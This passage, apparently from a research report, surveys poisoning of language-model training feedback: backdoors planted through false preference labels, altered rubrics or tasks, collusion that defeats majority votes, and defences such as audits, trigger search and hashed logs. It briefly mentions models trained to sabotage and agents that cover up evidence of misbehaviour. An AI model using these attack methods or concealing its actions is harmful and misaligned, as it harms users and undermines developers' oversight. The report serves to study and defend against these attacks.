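These results seem to conflict with those of Sanderson and colleagues, who planted a backdoor during fine-tuning and found that clean preference training almost eliminated it. One explanation is that their backdoor produced harmful answers, which the clean preference training specifically trained the model to avoid. Hu and colleagues' preference data also concerned harmful answers, so their agent would have learned little from it about running a strange command. This can't be the whole explanation, because their later training also included command-line work.

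Human feedback is useful to an attacker because it is applied late in training, which leaves less later training that might remove a backdoor. When the developer builds its next model from a new base model, it discards the old weights and any backdoor in them. But if it reuses the old labels, the poisoned ones could compromise the new model too.

### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports the unexpected result that some poisoned examples have little or no effect until a developer mixes them with clean ones.

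In their clearest experiment, the researchers told a copy of the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists to the training data, made for other users without the German instruction, the trained model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

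(A model can pass a trait to a copy of itself through apparently unrelated data, an effect that researchers call subliminal learning.)

Extra training time doesn't explain the result. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps, and it still didn't answer in German. Even training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers.

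Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the task with the trigger, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the German. It tends to credit the task, and an ordinary conversation with Michael doesn't involve continuing lists of numbers. Clean examples show the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. They express this in a simple formula for how much of the trait appears after the trigger:

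L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC)).

P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar they are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give about 3% of the trait. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 76%. With only 100 poisoned examples, the same clean data gives 6%, so the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples.

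The effect also appeared without subliminal learning. In one test, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the criteria for small tasks under a system prompt that asked it to. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt. When four fifths of the examples were clean answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7%, though it stayed at 4.5% under a normal prompt. When the clean data came from a set of mathematics problems instead, the rate under the gaming prompt was 6.0%, so the clean data had to resemble the poisoned data for the effect to appear.

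A developer's own data could easily provide this contrast. If one labelling vendor uses a distinctive template and the other vendors working on the same tasks do not, the template could accidentally become a trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing such marks before mixing data from different sources, but they haven't tested this.

All their language-model experiments trained small models to imitate written answers, mostly by training a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. They did not test preference labels. Still, the finding weakens the reassuring assumption that plenty of honest data on the same tasks will, at worst, leave a backdoor unchanged.

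### Altered rubrics and training tasks

If a model does the grading, a dishonest annotator has no labels to flip, but someone who edits the rubric can do the same damage with much less work. An annotator would have to give 5,000 wrong answers to falsify 5% of 100,000 comparisons, whereas changing a few sentences in the rubric could affect all 100,000.

*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such edits can reduce a judge's accuracy without lowering its score on the benchmark a developer would use to check it. The judge was the open model Qwen3-14B. The table shows its agreement with the reference labels in the two tests where agreement fell most.

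| Comparisons | Original rubric | Altered rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, benchmark | 68.6% | 70.6% |
| Safety, target data | 82.6% | 54.7% |
| Helpfulness, benchmark | 72.8% | 73.2% |
| Helpfulness, target data | 61.9% | 52.4% |

On the target data, the altered judge did little better than chance, while its benchmark scores improved slightly. Reading the rubric might not have revealed the problem either, because in blind comparisons human reviewers and two other models tended to prefer the altered rubrics to the originals.

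Ding and colleagues then used DPO to train small models on the judge's labels. A third model compared the trained models' answers on the target data, and preferred the model trained with the altered rubric only 40.2% of the time on helpfulness and 41.7% on safety. The damage was limited to flaws that users would complain about, though. In the study's examples, one altered rubric rewarded answers that were too short, and another treated refusal as the safest choice, so the model refused harmless questions. The study did not plant a hidden trigger or make a model more likely to help with crimes.

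The usual precautions reduced the loss on helpfulness more than the loss on safety. A majority vote of three judges cut the helpfulness loss from 9.5 percentage points to 5.8, but the safety loss only from 27.9 to 25.7. Checking the rubric against a second benchmark cut the helpfulness loss to 4.3 points and left the safety loss unchanged. A developer that found such a drop would have trouble proving sabotage, because honest editing can also cause drift. When Ding and colleagues revised a rubric only to raise its benchmark score, its accuracy on another set of safety comparisons fell from 69.8% to 65.1%.

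*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, warns that replacing a bad rubric doesn't reverse what a model has already learned from it. The trained weights stay as they are, but the developer can return to an earlier version of the model, restore the rubric and grade the answers again. Regrading 100,000 answers would cost under $1,000 at Lambert's price of less than a cent per judgement, while replacing the same number of human labels would cost at least $100,000. A rubric is also short enough for several people to approve every change, which would not be feasible for 100,000 separate labels.

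AI feedback therefore makes poisoning harder for an ordinary annotator and easier for someone with permission to edit a widely used rubric. Annotators who write a separate rubric for each prompt have less influence, because a bad rubric affects only the answers to that prompt.

Automatic checking has a similar weakness, because whoever supplies the training tasks can plant a backdoor without changing the program that checks the answers. *Backdoors in RLVR* did this with about 200 altered tasks, planting a jailbreak backdoor in models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The trigger then produced harmful answers in 60–76% of tests, up from 9–25% before training.

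### What the attacker would gain

Much of the research concerns backdoors that make an assistant answer harmful requests. Someone who only wants those answers has little reason to spend seven weeks labelling data. They could instead try a jailbreak, which may work the same afternoon, or use an open-weight model, where no company monitors how people use it.

An advertiser who wants false recommendations could also plant comments on web pages the assistant reads, which is easier than poisoning its feedback. Zhang and colleagues needed as few as 13 words on one page. A trained-in preference would last longer and wouldn't depend on which pages the assistant reads, but the advertiser could post hundreds of comments with the effort needed to train it in.

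Poisoning is more useful to attackers who can't use prompt injection because they can't place text where the target system will read it. A company's internal coding agent may read nothing from outside, but it will still read the company's own file names, and Hu and colleagues' most successful trigger was of this kind. An intelligence service might be willing to wait a year for a small chance of running commands inside such a company.

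That attacker would still have to choose between poisoning the feedback and poisoning the web. Hu and colleagues point out that the data for later training is usually private, while anyone can publish a web page that a developer might collect. Publishing 250 pages requires no interview, background check or convincing work history, but the pages are less certain to reach the training data because the developer may never collect them or may filter them out.

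An annotator's work has a much better chance of reaching a training set, and each example counts for more when the set is small. The victim would also pay for the attack. At $30 an hour, a saboteur who spent 35 days on false comparisons would earn about $8,400. The attacker risks exposure, since the vendor has a record of which account submitted each label, even if the name on the account is false.

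Feedback poisoning seems most useful to a patient attacker with a particular developer in mind. But annotators often don't know whose model they are training, so they would struggle to target a specific developer. An intruder with access to the vendor's project records would know which developer the data was for, and could change rubrics or written answers as well as labels.

### How practical the threat is

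The main argument for taking the threat seriously, made by Souly and colleagues, is that attacks become easier as training sets grow, because an attacker has more places to insert poison but needs about the same amount of it. Hu and colleagues found that success rose with model size, and they expect production models to be at least as vulnerable. Despite the usual reassurances, clean data can strengthen a backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues also found that two attacks which fail separately can succeed together, so a developer that tests each stage alone may underestimate the danger. Even if many attempts fail, one compromised version of a popular assistant would reach millions of people.

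The best argument that the threat is remote comes from Anthropic's account of the 250-document study. Anthropic argues that attackers' main difficulty is getting data they control into the training set at all, rather than inserting enough examples, and that the poison must then survive later training and any defences aimed at it. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data and the finished model.

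The experiments also tend to make attacks easier, often by letting the attacker see the whole dataset or poison several stages, without any filtering of the result. Even then, a model that has learned to favour poisoned answers may not produce them. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, models favoured the poisoned answer in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts.

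The evidence for a practical threat is strongest for poisoned web text and for attackers who can alter written answers or rubrics. It is much weaker for a lone annotator who only compares answers, particularly if the developer uses PPO with fresh prompts. Anthropic's point about access is less reassuring for feedback than for web pages, because a labelling job gives annotators the access that most attackers lack.

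A fairly simple experiment could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers could keep the number of false comparisons at about 2,000, increase the honest ones from 40,000 to several million, and put each model through all the usual later training. If the backdoor worked equally well throughout, one annotator could threaten even the largest preference datasets. If it faded, an attacker would need a large group of accomplices or a way into the vendor's systems. None of these studies includes that test, and the companies that make the assistants are best able to run it.

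## Detecting poisoned data and backdoored models

Until somebody runs that experiment, developers can't know how many false labels their training would tolerate, so they have good reason to look for false labels. They can check the labels before training, choose a training method that limits the damage, or test the finished model. Checking labels is the cheapest option, but most checks work better against lazy annotators than dishonest ones.

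### Test questions and worker statistics

A developer can hide test questions with known answers among an annotator's ordinary tasks. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists agreement with these "gold labels" and agreement between annotators as ways to validate annotations. It adds that companies' technical reports often explain such choices only partly or not at all.

Test questions quickly expose an annotator who clicks at random. With two possible answers per question, this annotator has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting at least 18 out of 20 right. An annotator who lies 5% of the time is much harder to spot. If honest annotators get 95% of test questions right, they average 38 out of 40 and the liar averages about 36, a difference within normal variation. With 400 questions, the averages are 380 and 362, a gap of about four standard deviations.

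Enough test questions would therefore catch this annotator, but not one who is planting a backdoor and lies only when the trigger is present, because the developer doesn't know the trigger and so can't put it in a test question.

Statistics on each worker's consistency are of limited use for detecting saboteurs, because honest workers are inconsistent too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of similar prompts scored by the same person in two public datasets, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. It found that inconsistency was routine for the typical annotator, not confined to an unreliable few. A developer that dismissed every erratic worker would lose many honest ones, including some whose opinions are merely unusual, and might keep a careful saboteur whose record was better than most.

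### How far a majority vote protects

Suppose a share p of the annotators is hostile, and the vendor draws three at random for each comparison. The hostile ones form a majority with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If p is 5%, this is about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single annotator per comparison. At Lambert's price of a dollar or more per label, two extra labels on each of 100,000 comparisons would cost at least $200,000.

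| How the vendor collects votes, with 5% of annotators hostile | Comparisons the hostile annotators decide |
|---|---|
| One annotator per comparison | 5% |
| Three at random, honest annotators always agree | 0.7% |
| Five at random, honest annotators always agree | 0.1% |
| Three at random, honest annotators disagree 27% of the time | 4.4% |
| Three, with the hostile accounts choosing the same comparisons | 7.5% |

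The 27% is the rate at which OpenAI's InstructGPT annotators disagreed, and at that rate voting hardly helps.

The 0.7% figure also assumes that annotators are drawn independently, so drawing one hostile annotator doesn't make the next more likely to be hostile. Colluding accounts can break this assumption. Suppose one person runs 20 of a project's 400 accounts, and the platform lets annotators choose their own tasks. If the project has 10,000 comparisons with three votes each, and every account does the same amount of work, these 20 accounts cast 1,500 of the 30,000 votes. By placing two votes on each comparison they target, they decide 750 comparisons, compared with about 73 under random assignment.

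Task assignments can also lose their independence on a platform that doesn't let workers choose their tasks. For example, the platform might give tasks to whoever is online. If only 60 accounts are active at 3 a.m., including all 20 of the saboteur's, the saboteur's accounts will hold a majority on 26% of the tasks given out at that hour.

Statistical methods for combining labels often assume that honest annotators are each better than chance and that, given the right answer, their responses are independent of one another. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states this assumption explicitly. Its method for finding adversaries also needs more than K² honest annotators when there are K possible answers, so a choice between two requires at least five, which is easy to satisfy. Independence is more doubtful for preferences, because two honest people may both favour the longer answer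 for the same bad reason, and there may be no right answer.

The survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) warns that colluders can be particularly damaging to methods that assume independence. The simulated colluders in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) all give the same label, so their errors don't cancel out as careless errors do.

Unusually high agreement between two accounts might reveal collusion, but only after they have labelled many of the same comparisons. If honest pairs agree 73% of the time, and two colluders coordinate on 5% of their tasks and label honestly otherwise, the colluders agree about 74.4% of the time. Separating those rates by three standard deviations would take nearly 10,000 shared comparisons. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes defences that cluster accounts to find those controlled by one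 person, and reports that one such defence detected several attackers accurately at low cost. Shared payment details or login times would probably expose colluding accounts sooner than their labels would.

### Separating the writer from the ranker

Rando and Tramèr's attack requires the same person to write the prompt and rank the answers, so giving these jobs to different people would make the attack much harder.

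Suppose 5% of the annotators are hostile and put the trigger in every prompt they write. In a dataset of 42,500 comparisons, about 2,125 prompts would contain it. If the hostile annotators ranked the answers themselves, all 2,125 labels could be false, which is about as many as Rando and Tramèr needed to backdoor an assistant. If one other annotator, chosen at random, ranked each pair, only about 106 labels would be false. If three randomly chosen annotators ranked each pair and the majority decided, the number would fall to about 15, and the other 2,110 labels would work against the backdoor.

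This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it assumes that honest people recognise the harmful answer. Assignment still has to be random, because an accomplice who saw the trigger would also know which answers to rank falsely. The separation also doesn't help with written example answers, because the model learns to copy them without any comparison.

### Training with and without a vendor's data

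Buyers usually inspect only 3–5% of a delivery by hand, according to 虎嗅网. Training one model with a vendor's batch and another without it tests the whole batch, but the results are noisy. 虎嗅网 reports that developers often judge data by eye or by training a very small model, and that the same batch can look good at one company and bad at another.

A developer also has to decide whether to test the batch alone or as part of the full training mixture. When Clarke and colleagues trained models to game grading criteria, the problem was much clearer in the mixture. Training only on the poisoned examples gave 6.7% misaligned answers under the triggering prompt, and training only on clean ones gave 5.4%, so a buyer comparing the two batches separately would have seen almost no difference.

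Training a model on the full mixture, then retraining it without each vendor's data in turn, could reveal this kind of interaction. With ten vendors, this takes 11 training runs, and finding two vendors whose data is harmful only in combination could take dozens more. The tests would also have to include the triggering prompt, since the mixed-data model behaved normally without it.

Some researchers try to judge data one example at a time. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a model reads a row of training data and judges whether many rows like it would contribute to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. The method in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) starts from a harmful answer and looks for training examples that would push the model's weights in a similar direction. This is a sensible way to investigate a known fault, but it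 requires a harmful answer, and a backdoored model won't produce one until it is given the trigger.

### Training that tolerates false labels

A developer who can't find the false labels can try to limit their effect. The simplest approach treats them as random errors. If each label has a probability ε of being wrong, the developer replaces the usual loss with

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) · loss(label as given) − ε · loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

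Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on correct labels. But the correction also strengthens each label's effect on training, initially by a factor of 2.5 when the assumed flip rate ε is 0.3, and it relies on the errors to cancel. A saboteur's errors all push training in the same direction, so they don't cancel and the correction amplifies them.

Yang, Xu and Lai, who earlier calculated how few flips an attack on DPO needs, proposed a defence against deliberate flips in October 2026. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, they give each comparison an impact score,

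impact = β · ‖features of one answer − features of the other‖,

which measures how much flipping its label would change the training. A flip reverses the direction of the difference but not its size, so the developer can calculate the score without knowing which labels are false. Their method, Trim-K, discards the K comparisons with the highest scores, where K is the largest number of flips the developer expects. For a simple class of models, they prove that any attack with at most K flips can shift the average training gradient by no more than

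(error from discarding honest data) + K · δ / (N − K).

N is the number of comparisons, and δ is the highest impact score among those that remain. The developer therefore gives up some honest data to limit the worst case.

The test of the method used 160,000 comparisons drawn from Reddit, with 30% of the labels flipped. The table shows how far each trained model was from one trained on the clean labels, with 0 meaning no difference. Some versions include a penalty that pulls the model towards its starting point.

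| Training method | No flips | Random flips | Flips with the highest impact | Flips chosen to reach a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with the penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with the penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random errors | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

The correction for random errors was the best method against random flips but by far the worst against the targeted attack. Trim-K worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons it discards. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, along with many that had not been flipped, and did worse than no defence until the researchers added the penalty.

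At realistic poisoning rates, even the version with the penalty is hard to recommend. In smaller tests with 5% of the labels flipped, it left the model further from the clean model than ordinary DPO did on all three datasets. On Anthropic's data, the distance was 0.039 with the penalty and 0.015 with ordinary DPO. The penalty helped only at higher rates, and the paper describes 30% as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common attacks are.

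The main tests trained a linear scoring rule on 384 numbers that a small, frozen network had computed from each text, and a preliminary extension used a network with eight hidden units. None of these tests used a full language model. The targeted attack also tried to reverse the model's preferences in general, so the results provide little evidence about backdoors.

These methods assume that the attacker finishes before training starts. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who watches the model learn and adapts, as a user who keeps rating answers could. It derives limits on the damage from any such strategy, but works them out only for estimating an average and for simple linear classifiers. Damage to an average is easy to limit. If every score lies between 0 and 10 and 2% come from attackers, those scores can move the average by at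 most 0.2, but nobody has a comparable limit for a chat assistant.

### Looking inside the reward model

*SAFER* uses a sparse autoencoder to find which properties of an answer affect a reward model's score, since the score alone doesn't show this. The autoencoder is a second network that represents the reward model's internal activity as a combination of features, with only a few active at a time. People can often name what a feature responds to. *SAFER*'s autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once, and one of the most informative responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.

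To find the features related to safety, the researchers compared how active each one was in chosen and rejected answers:

contrast = (activity in chosen − activity in rejected) / (activity in both + C),

where C is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the most contrasting features for their relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32. These features give every comparison a score, which is high if the preferred answer looks much safer than the rejected one and low if it looks more dangerous.

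Researchers trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons, then trained them again without the lowest-scoring 4%. Accuracy on a safety benchmark rose from 92.3% to 94.2% for the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the larger. When 4% was removed at random instead, accuracy was 93.0% for the smaller model and 94.3% for the larger. The gains are small, but they suggest that some of the discarded labels were bad.

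An attacker can use the same scores to choose which labels to flip. Flipping the highest-scoring 0.5% of comparisons cut the smaller model's safety accuracy to 83.1% with almost no change in its ordinary chat score, while flipping a random 0.5% did no damage.

The researchers did not test whether the method finds labels that someone else has falsified. It should catch Rando and Tramèr's false labels, which mark a plainly harmful answer as the better one and so should get very low scores. A label that favours a soft drink brand involves no safety feature, so the method would probably miss it unless the developer looked for brand-related features.

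### Testing the finished model

Behavioural tests can uncover a bias even when nobody knows its source. Qureshi summarises an interview in which the researcher Owain Evans described one such test on Anthropic's Claude. The model gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. Changing one name and comparing the answers takes little effort and works on a model of any size. However, this method finds only the biases somebody thinks to test for, and it can't show whether anyone planted them.

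Ordinary test prompts may also be insensitive to poisoning. *Emergent misalignment evident in activations*, a forum post, describes an experiment that used 20 prompts to test models trained on increasing shares of poisoned data. A prompt counted as exposing the problem once two judging models both rated the answer at least 10 points worse than a clean model's. With the first set of prompts, the poisoned share had to reach about 91% on average before this happened. An automated agent then rewrote the prompts and lowered this average, but the models' internal activations had revealed the problem at low shares.

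#### Searching for an unknown trigger

A detector can't try every possible trigger, so it has to look for a side effect of the backdoor. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested this approach on a 7-billion-parameter model with a known fault. When a prompt contained "can you", the model gave two kinds of answer, good ones that mentioned "AI" and poor ones that didn't.

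The detector collects 512 answers to each prompt, along with the model's internal representations of them. It uses half of the answers to find the direction that best separates high-reward from low-reward answers, then checks whether the other half forms two clusters along that direction. Out of 200 prompts, 50 showed a clear split in the faulty model and only 2 did in an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in those 50 prompts was "can you", so the detector had in effect recovered the trigger.

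The detector was much weaker at finding individual triggered prompts. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random triggered prompt above a random untriggered one, was 0.74, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Its false-positive rate was 56%. If one prompt in 1,000 contained a trigger, it would flag about 560 harmless prompts for each triggered one, even if it caught every triggered prompt. The phrase count is more promising because it needs only a pattern across many prompts.

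The detector also depends on the answers splitting into two groups. A backdoor that always produced the same kind of harmful answer might leave only one group, and Hahm and colleagues did not test that case.

#### Exercises with a planted flaw

The most realistic test of a detection method is to hide a flaw in a model and have people or programs search for it. In January 2026 Anthropic published a test of whether its pre-release audits could catch models trained to sabotage the company openly, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Alignment Science Blog*. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026), a monthly research digest, reports that the audits caught the overt saboteurs, but only when people read transcripts of the models' behaviour. Automated agents working alone missed subtler sabotage. An overt saboteur is also easier to catch than a backdoor, because it may misbehave in many situations.

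Another issue of *AI safety at the frontier* points out that earlier exercises used only a handful of specially built models, so a success might reflect how the researchers had built a particular model. The small sample also makes success rates uncertain, since a method that found the flaw in four out of five models could have a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. AuditBench, a newer benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, lets researchers compare auditing techniques more systematically.

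Auditors can search the research code for sabotage as well as the model. *AI safety at the frontier* reported in its April 2026 issue that, in a test on 11 sabotaged AI-safety codebases, the best language model reached an AUROC of 0.77 and people working with a model's help did slightly worse. Sabotage is probably even harder to find in a model's billions of numerical weights than in code, which auditors can read line by line.

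### Harmful data that passes a safety screen

Developers screen training data for harmful content, but a clean result doesn't guarantee a safe model. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data could pass a screen similar to those Anthropic uses in production and still make a small research model misaligned. Anthropic uses this screening as one of several defences and never deployed the models trained in this research.

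Even a filter much better than any real one may fail to remove poisoned data. *AI safety at the frontier* describes a study that poisoned models through subliminal learning. The poisoning still worked after idealised filtering and a complete rewording of the text, and it worked across different base models. A developer facing such data would have to rely on testing the trained model.

### Honest labels that reinforce a bias

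Hahm and colleagues show that entirely honest labels can reinforce a fault in a model. In RLHF, the model under training usually writes the answers that annotators compare. If its better answers also happen to promote a brand, annotators will choose them for their quality. Because the labels don't record why an answer won, the reward model may learn to reward the promotion too. Checks on annotators all rely on bad training data containing bad labels, so none of them would catch this.

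Hahm and colleagues call this alignment tampering. To demonstrate it, they fine-tuned the model described above so that, after the trigger, its better answers tended to contain the word "AI". They then generated four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and paired the best with the worst. In 41% of pairs, only the best answer contained "AI", while in 0.12% only the worst did. A survey of human annotators gave similar figures of 36% and 1.3%.

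When two answers had similar content and differed mainly in whether they mentioned "AI", GPT-4.1 ranked the one without it higher 79% of the time. Yet training on its rankings, with either PPO or DPO, raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to nearly 100%. Many of the test prompts did not contain the trigger, so the behavior had spread well beyond the prompts that first produced it.

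The same thing happened, though less strongly, with nine more serious biases, including sexism, promotion of Tesla, and self-preservation. These tests used the reward model only to select the best of up to 16 answers, not to train the model further.

Replacing the reward model didn't solve the problem. Four independent reward models, all preferring answers without "AI" when the content was otherwise similar, still chose biased answers more and more often because those answers were better. When Hahm and colleagues used the tampered labels to train a different, ordinary model with 4 billion parameters, its use of "AI" also rose, from 10% to 21%.

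An attacker who writes example answers for fine-tuning could mention a product in the good ones and leave it out of the mediocre ones. Honest annotators would then prefer the answers that mention the product, so the attacker wouldn't need to corrupt any preference labels. Test questions, majority votes and worker statistics would reveal nothing wrong with these labels, since the annotators did their job well. Comparing models trained with and without the data might even make the data look valuable, because the answers do improve.

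Hahm and colleagues tried several existing remedies. Two specialised reward models limited the bias to 59% and 67% of answers, but the trained models beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. With a third, the trained model won more than 90% of comparisons, but the bias appeared in 100% of answers. Collecting new labels and retraining the reward model suppressed the bias by the fifth round, but quality again improved more slowly.

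The fault in these experiments was deliberate and unusually strong, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether it arises in normal training. A weaker link between quality and bias still tripled the bias, from 11% to 33%, when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers. When the researchers made the biased and unbiased answers equally good, the bias stopped growing. A developer could therefore add comparisons between answers of equal quality that differ only in the bias, so that honest annotators would judge the bias itself. But the developer would first have to suspect that particular bias.

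## What an audit of the training pipeline would require

An audit of the training pipeline checks whether the companies involved can show who made each label and under what instructions, whether anyone altered it later, whether it entered a given training run, and whether the model on sale came from that run. It also checks that their answers are true. Once somebody suspects a particular bias, an investigator's task changes from searching for bad data to tracing one behaviour back to its source, which would require these answers.

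| Question | Record needed | Who holds it | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the label? | An account number on every label, with identity checks and login records for the account | The vendor, or the subcontractor that hired the annotator | Match a sample of accounts to identity and payment records, and interview some annotators |
| Under what instructions? | Every dated version of the instructions and rubric | The developer and the vendor, each with its own version | Compare the two sets, and ask annotators what they saw |
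| Did anyone alter it later? | A signed fingerprint of the label at submission, and a log of edits | The vendor, ideally with a copy elsewhere | Recalculate the fingerprint from the label used in training |
| Did it enter a given training run? | A list of the exact data used, after filtering | The developer | Look for the label's fingerprint in the list, and repeat part of the training |
| Did the released model come from that run? | A fingerprint of the final weights, and a log of which version answered which requests | The developer, and any cloud company that runs the model | Compare the fingerprint with that of the running model |

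No company holds all of these records. A developer may know an annotator only as an account number, and a vendor can't see which labels the developer kept. An auditor therefore needs help from at least two companies, and from more if the vendor used subcontractors. The auditor also needs the labels that reviewers rejected, because a biased reviewer can skew a dataset by rejecting labels selectively, even if every remaining label is sincere.

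### Tracing a fault back to its labels

Suppose a law firm uses an assistant to review contracts. The assistant normally warns about clauses that make one side pay for the other's mistakes, but a partner notices that it gives no warning when the contract names a certain arbitration centre. This also happens in new conversations with the memory cleared, so the cause is probably in the weights or in the developer's standing instructions. The developer calls in an auditor, who finds nothing about arbitration in the instructions.

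The auditor first has to establish which model the firm was using. The firm knows only the product's name, and the developer ran three versions under that name during the month. The developer's log records which version answered each request and identifies that version's weights. Without the log, the auditor might spend weeks examining a version that never had the fault.

The developer also kept a copy of the model from the end of each training stage. The fault is absent after supervised fine-tuning and present after preference training, which used 120,000 comparisons from four vendors. The auditor searches these comparisons for the arbitration centre and finds 300 that mention it, all from one vendor. In 285 of them, the preferred answer ignores the clause. The search is possible only because the developer saved a manifest, a list of the exact data used in the run. The auditor could learn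 from the vendor's invoices only that the developer had bought the labels, not whether it had trained on them.

Finding the labels doesn't prove that they caused the fault. To test this, the developer repeats the preference stage without the 285 comparisons, and the warnings come back.

In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, set out what outsiders would need to investigate an AI agent's misbehaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix addresses the cause. Investigators would need to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or reconstruct the incident, and interview staff. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

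The auditor in the law firm's case next checks whether anyone changed the labels after the annotators submitted them. The vendor's platform took a fingerprint of each label at submission, and all 285 match the labels in the training set. Fingerprints from before 24 March 2026 would have let Mercor determine whether its intruder had altered any labels.

The instructions in force at the time told annotators to mark down any answer that missed such a clause. If the vendor had kept only the latest version of its manual, the auditor couldn't have ruled out that someone had deleted that instruction for a week and misled honest annotators.

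Six accounts produced 270 of the 285 labels. If a subcontractor had supplied the workers and kept no records, the auditors would have six account numbers and nobody to question. In this case, the vendor can match the accounts to six qualified lawyers, who all say that the centre's rules make such clauses unenforceable, so a warning would only waste the client's time.

Other lawyers tell the auditor that this is wrong. The six may have colluded, or one of them may have made an honest mistake in the project's group chat and persuaded the others. The labels are consistent with either explanation, so evidence of collusion would have to come from elsewhere, such as messages or bank accounts. The developer can repair the assistant without knowing which happened, by correcting the labels and repeating the last stage of training.

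### Signed logs and attestations

The fingerprints in this example are hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a code of fixed length, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different code. A vendor can chain its records together by including the previous hash in each new one:

h_n = H(record_n, h_(n−1)),

where H is the hash function. Anyone who changes record 500 also changes its hash and every later one. An intruder who controlled the whole platform could recalculate them all, so the vendor should send the latest hash to the developer every day, or publish it. The intruder could then alter only the labels submitted since the last one without creating a mismatch.

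A related method, the Merkle tree, combines the hashes in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash represents the whole dataset. To prove that a label belongs to a dataset of about a million, the vendor has to show only 20 other hashes, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. With the common SHA-256 function, these take up 640 bytes, and the auditor sees none of the other labels. The vendor also has to add a secret random number to each record before hashing it. A preference label has only two possible values, so without that number, somebody who knew the prompt and the answers could hash both versions and see which one matched.

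A digital signature shows that a record was signed with a particular secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. It doesn't show who used the key, so labels from a rented account would still carry a valid signature.

An attestation is a signed statement about how somebody produced a dataset or a model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that checks such statements before anything enters training or release. The attestation for a training run would list the datasets and their hashes, the sampling method, the code, the software and hardware, the main settings, and the hash of the resulting model. The gate would admit, block or quarantine each item and log the decision.

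In Tan and colleagues' worked example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run hidden code when loaded. The gate quarantines the file and lists what is missing. A developer could treat an unsigned delivery of labels the same way. The proposal is a four-page position paper, and Tan and colleagues have not yet measured how much the gate would slow work down or how often it would stop harmless files. Much of the proposal also consists of scanning for malicious code, which a file of preference labels normally doesn't contain.

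The auditing tools need protection too. Tan and colleagues' reference tools include Trivy, the scanner that TeamPCP compromised on its way to LiteLLM and Mercor. In October 2026, METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record what AI agents do as critical to security, because agents are starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour. For instance, an agent that prepares training data shouldn't be able to edit the log of its own work.

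Even a perfect log can't show that a label was sincere. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that checking a file's integrity cannot rule out a backdoor. In an attack like Rando and Tramèr's, all 2,100 or so false comparisons would pass such a check, because the annotator did make them under the real instructions and nobody altered them afterwards.

But good records limit the damage once something else has exposed the saboteur. If that person is one of 400 equally busy annotators, the developer can use the records to discard only that person's labels, which are 0.25% of the total. Without records, the developer has to discard the whole dataset or go on trusting it.

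### Proving what went into a model

A signed manifest shows only what the developer claims to have trained on. That will often be enough in a poisoning case, since the developer is also a victim and wants the truth. But a developer might want to hide that it used suspect data, or that it failed to remove the data after promising to. An outsider who doubts the manifest needs evidence that the listed data, and no other, produced the model's weights.

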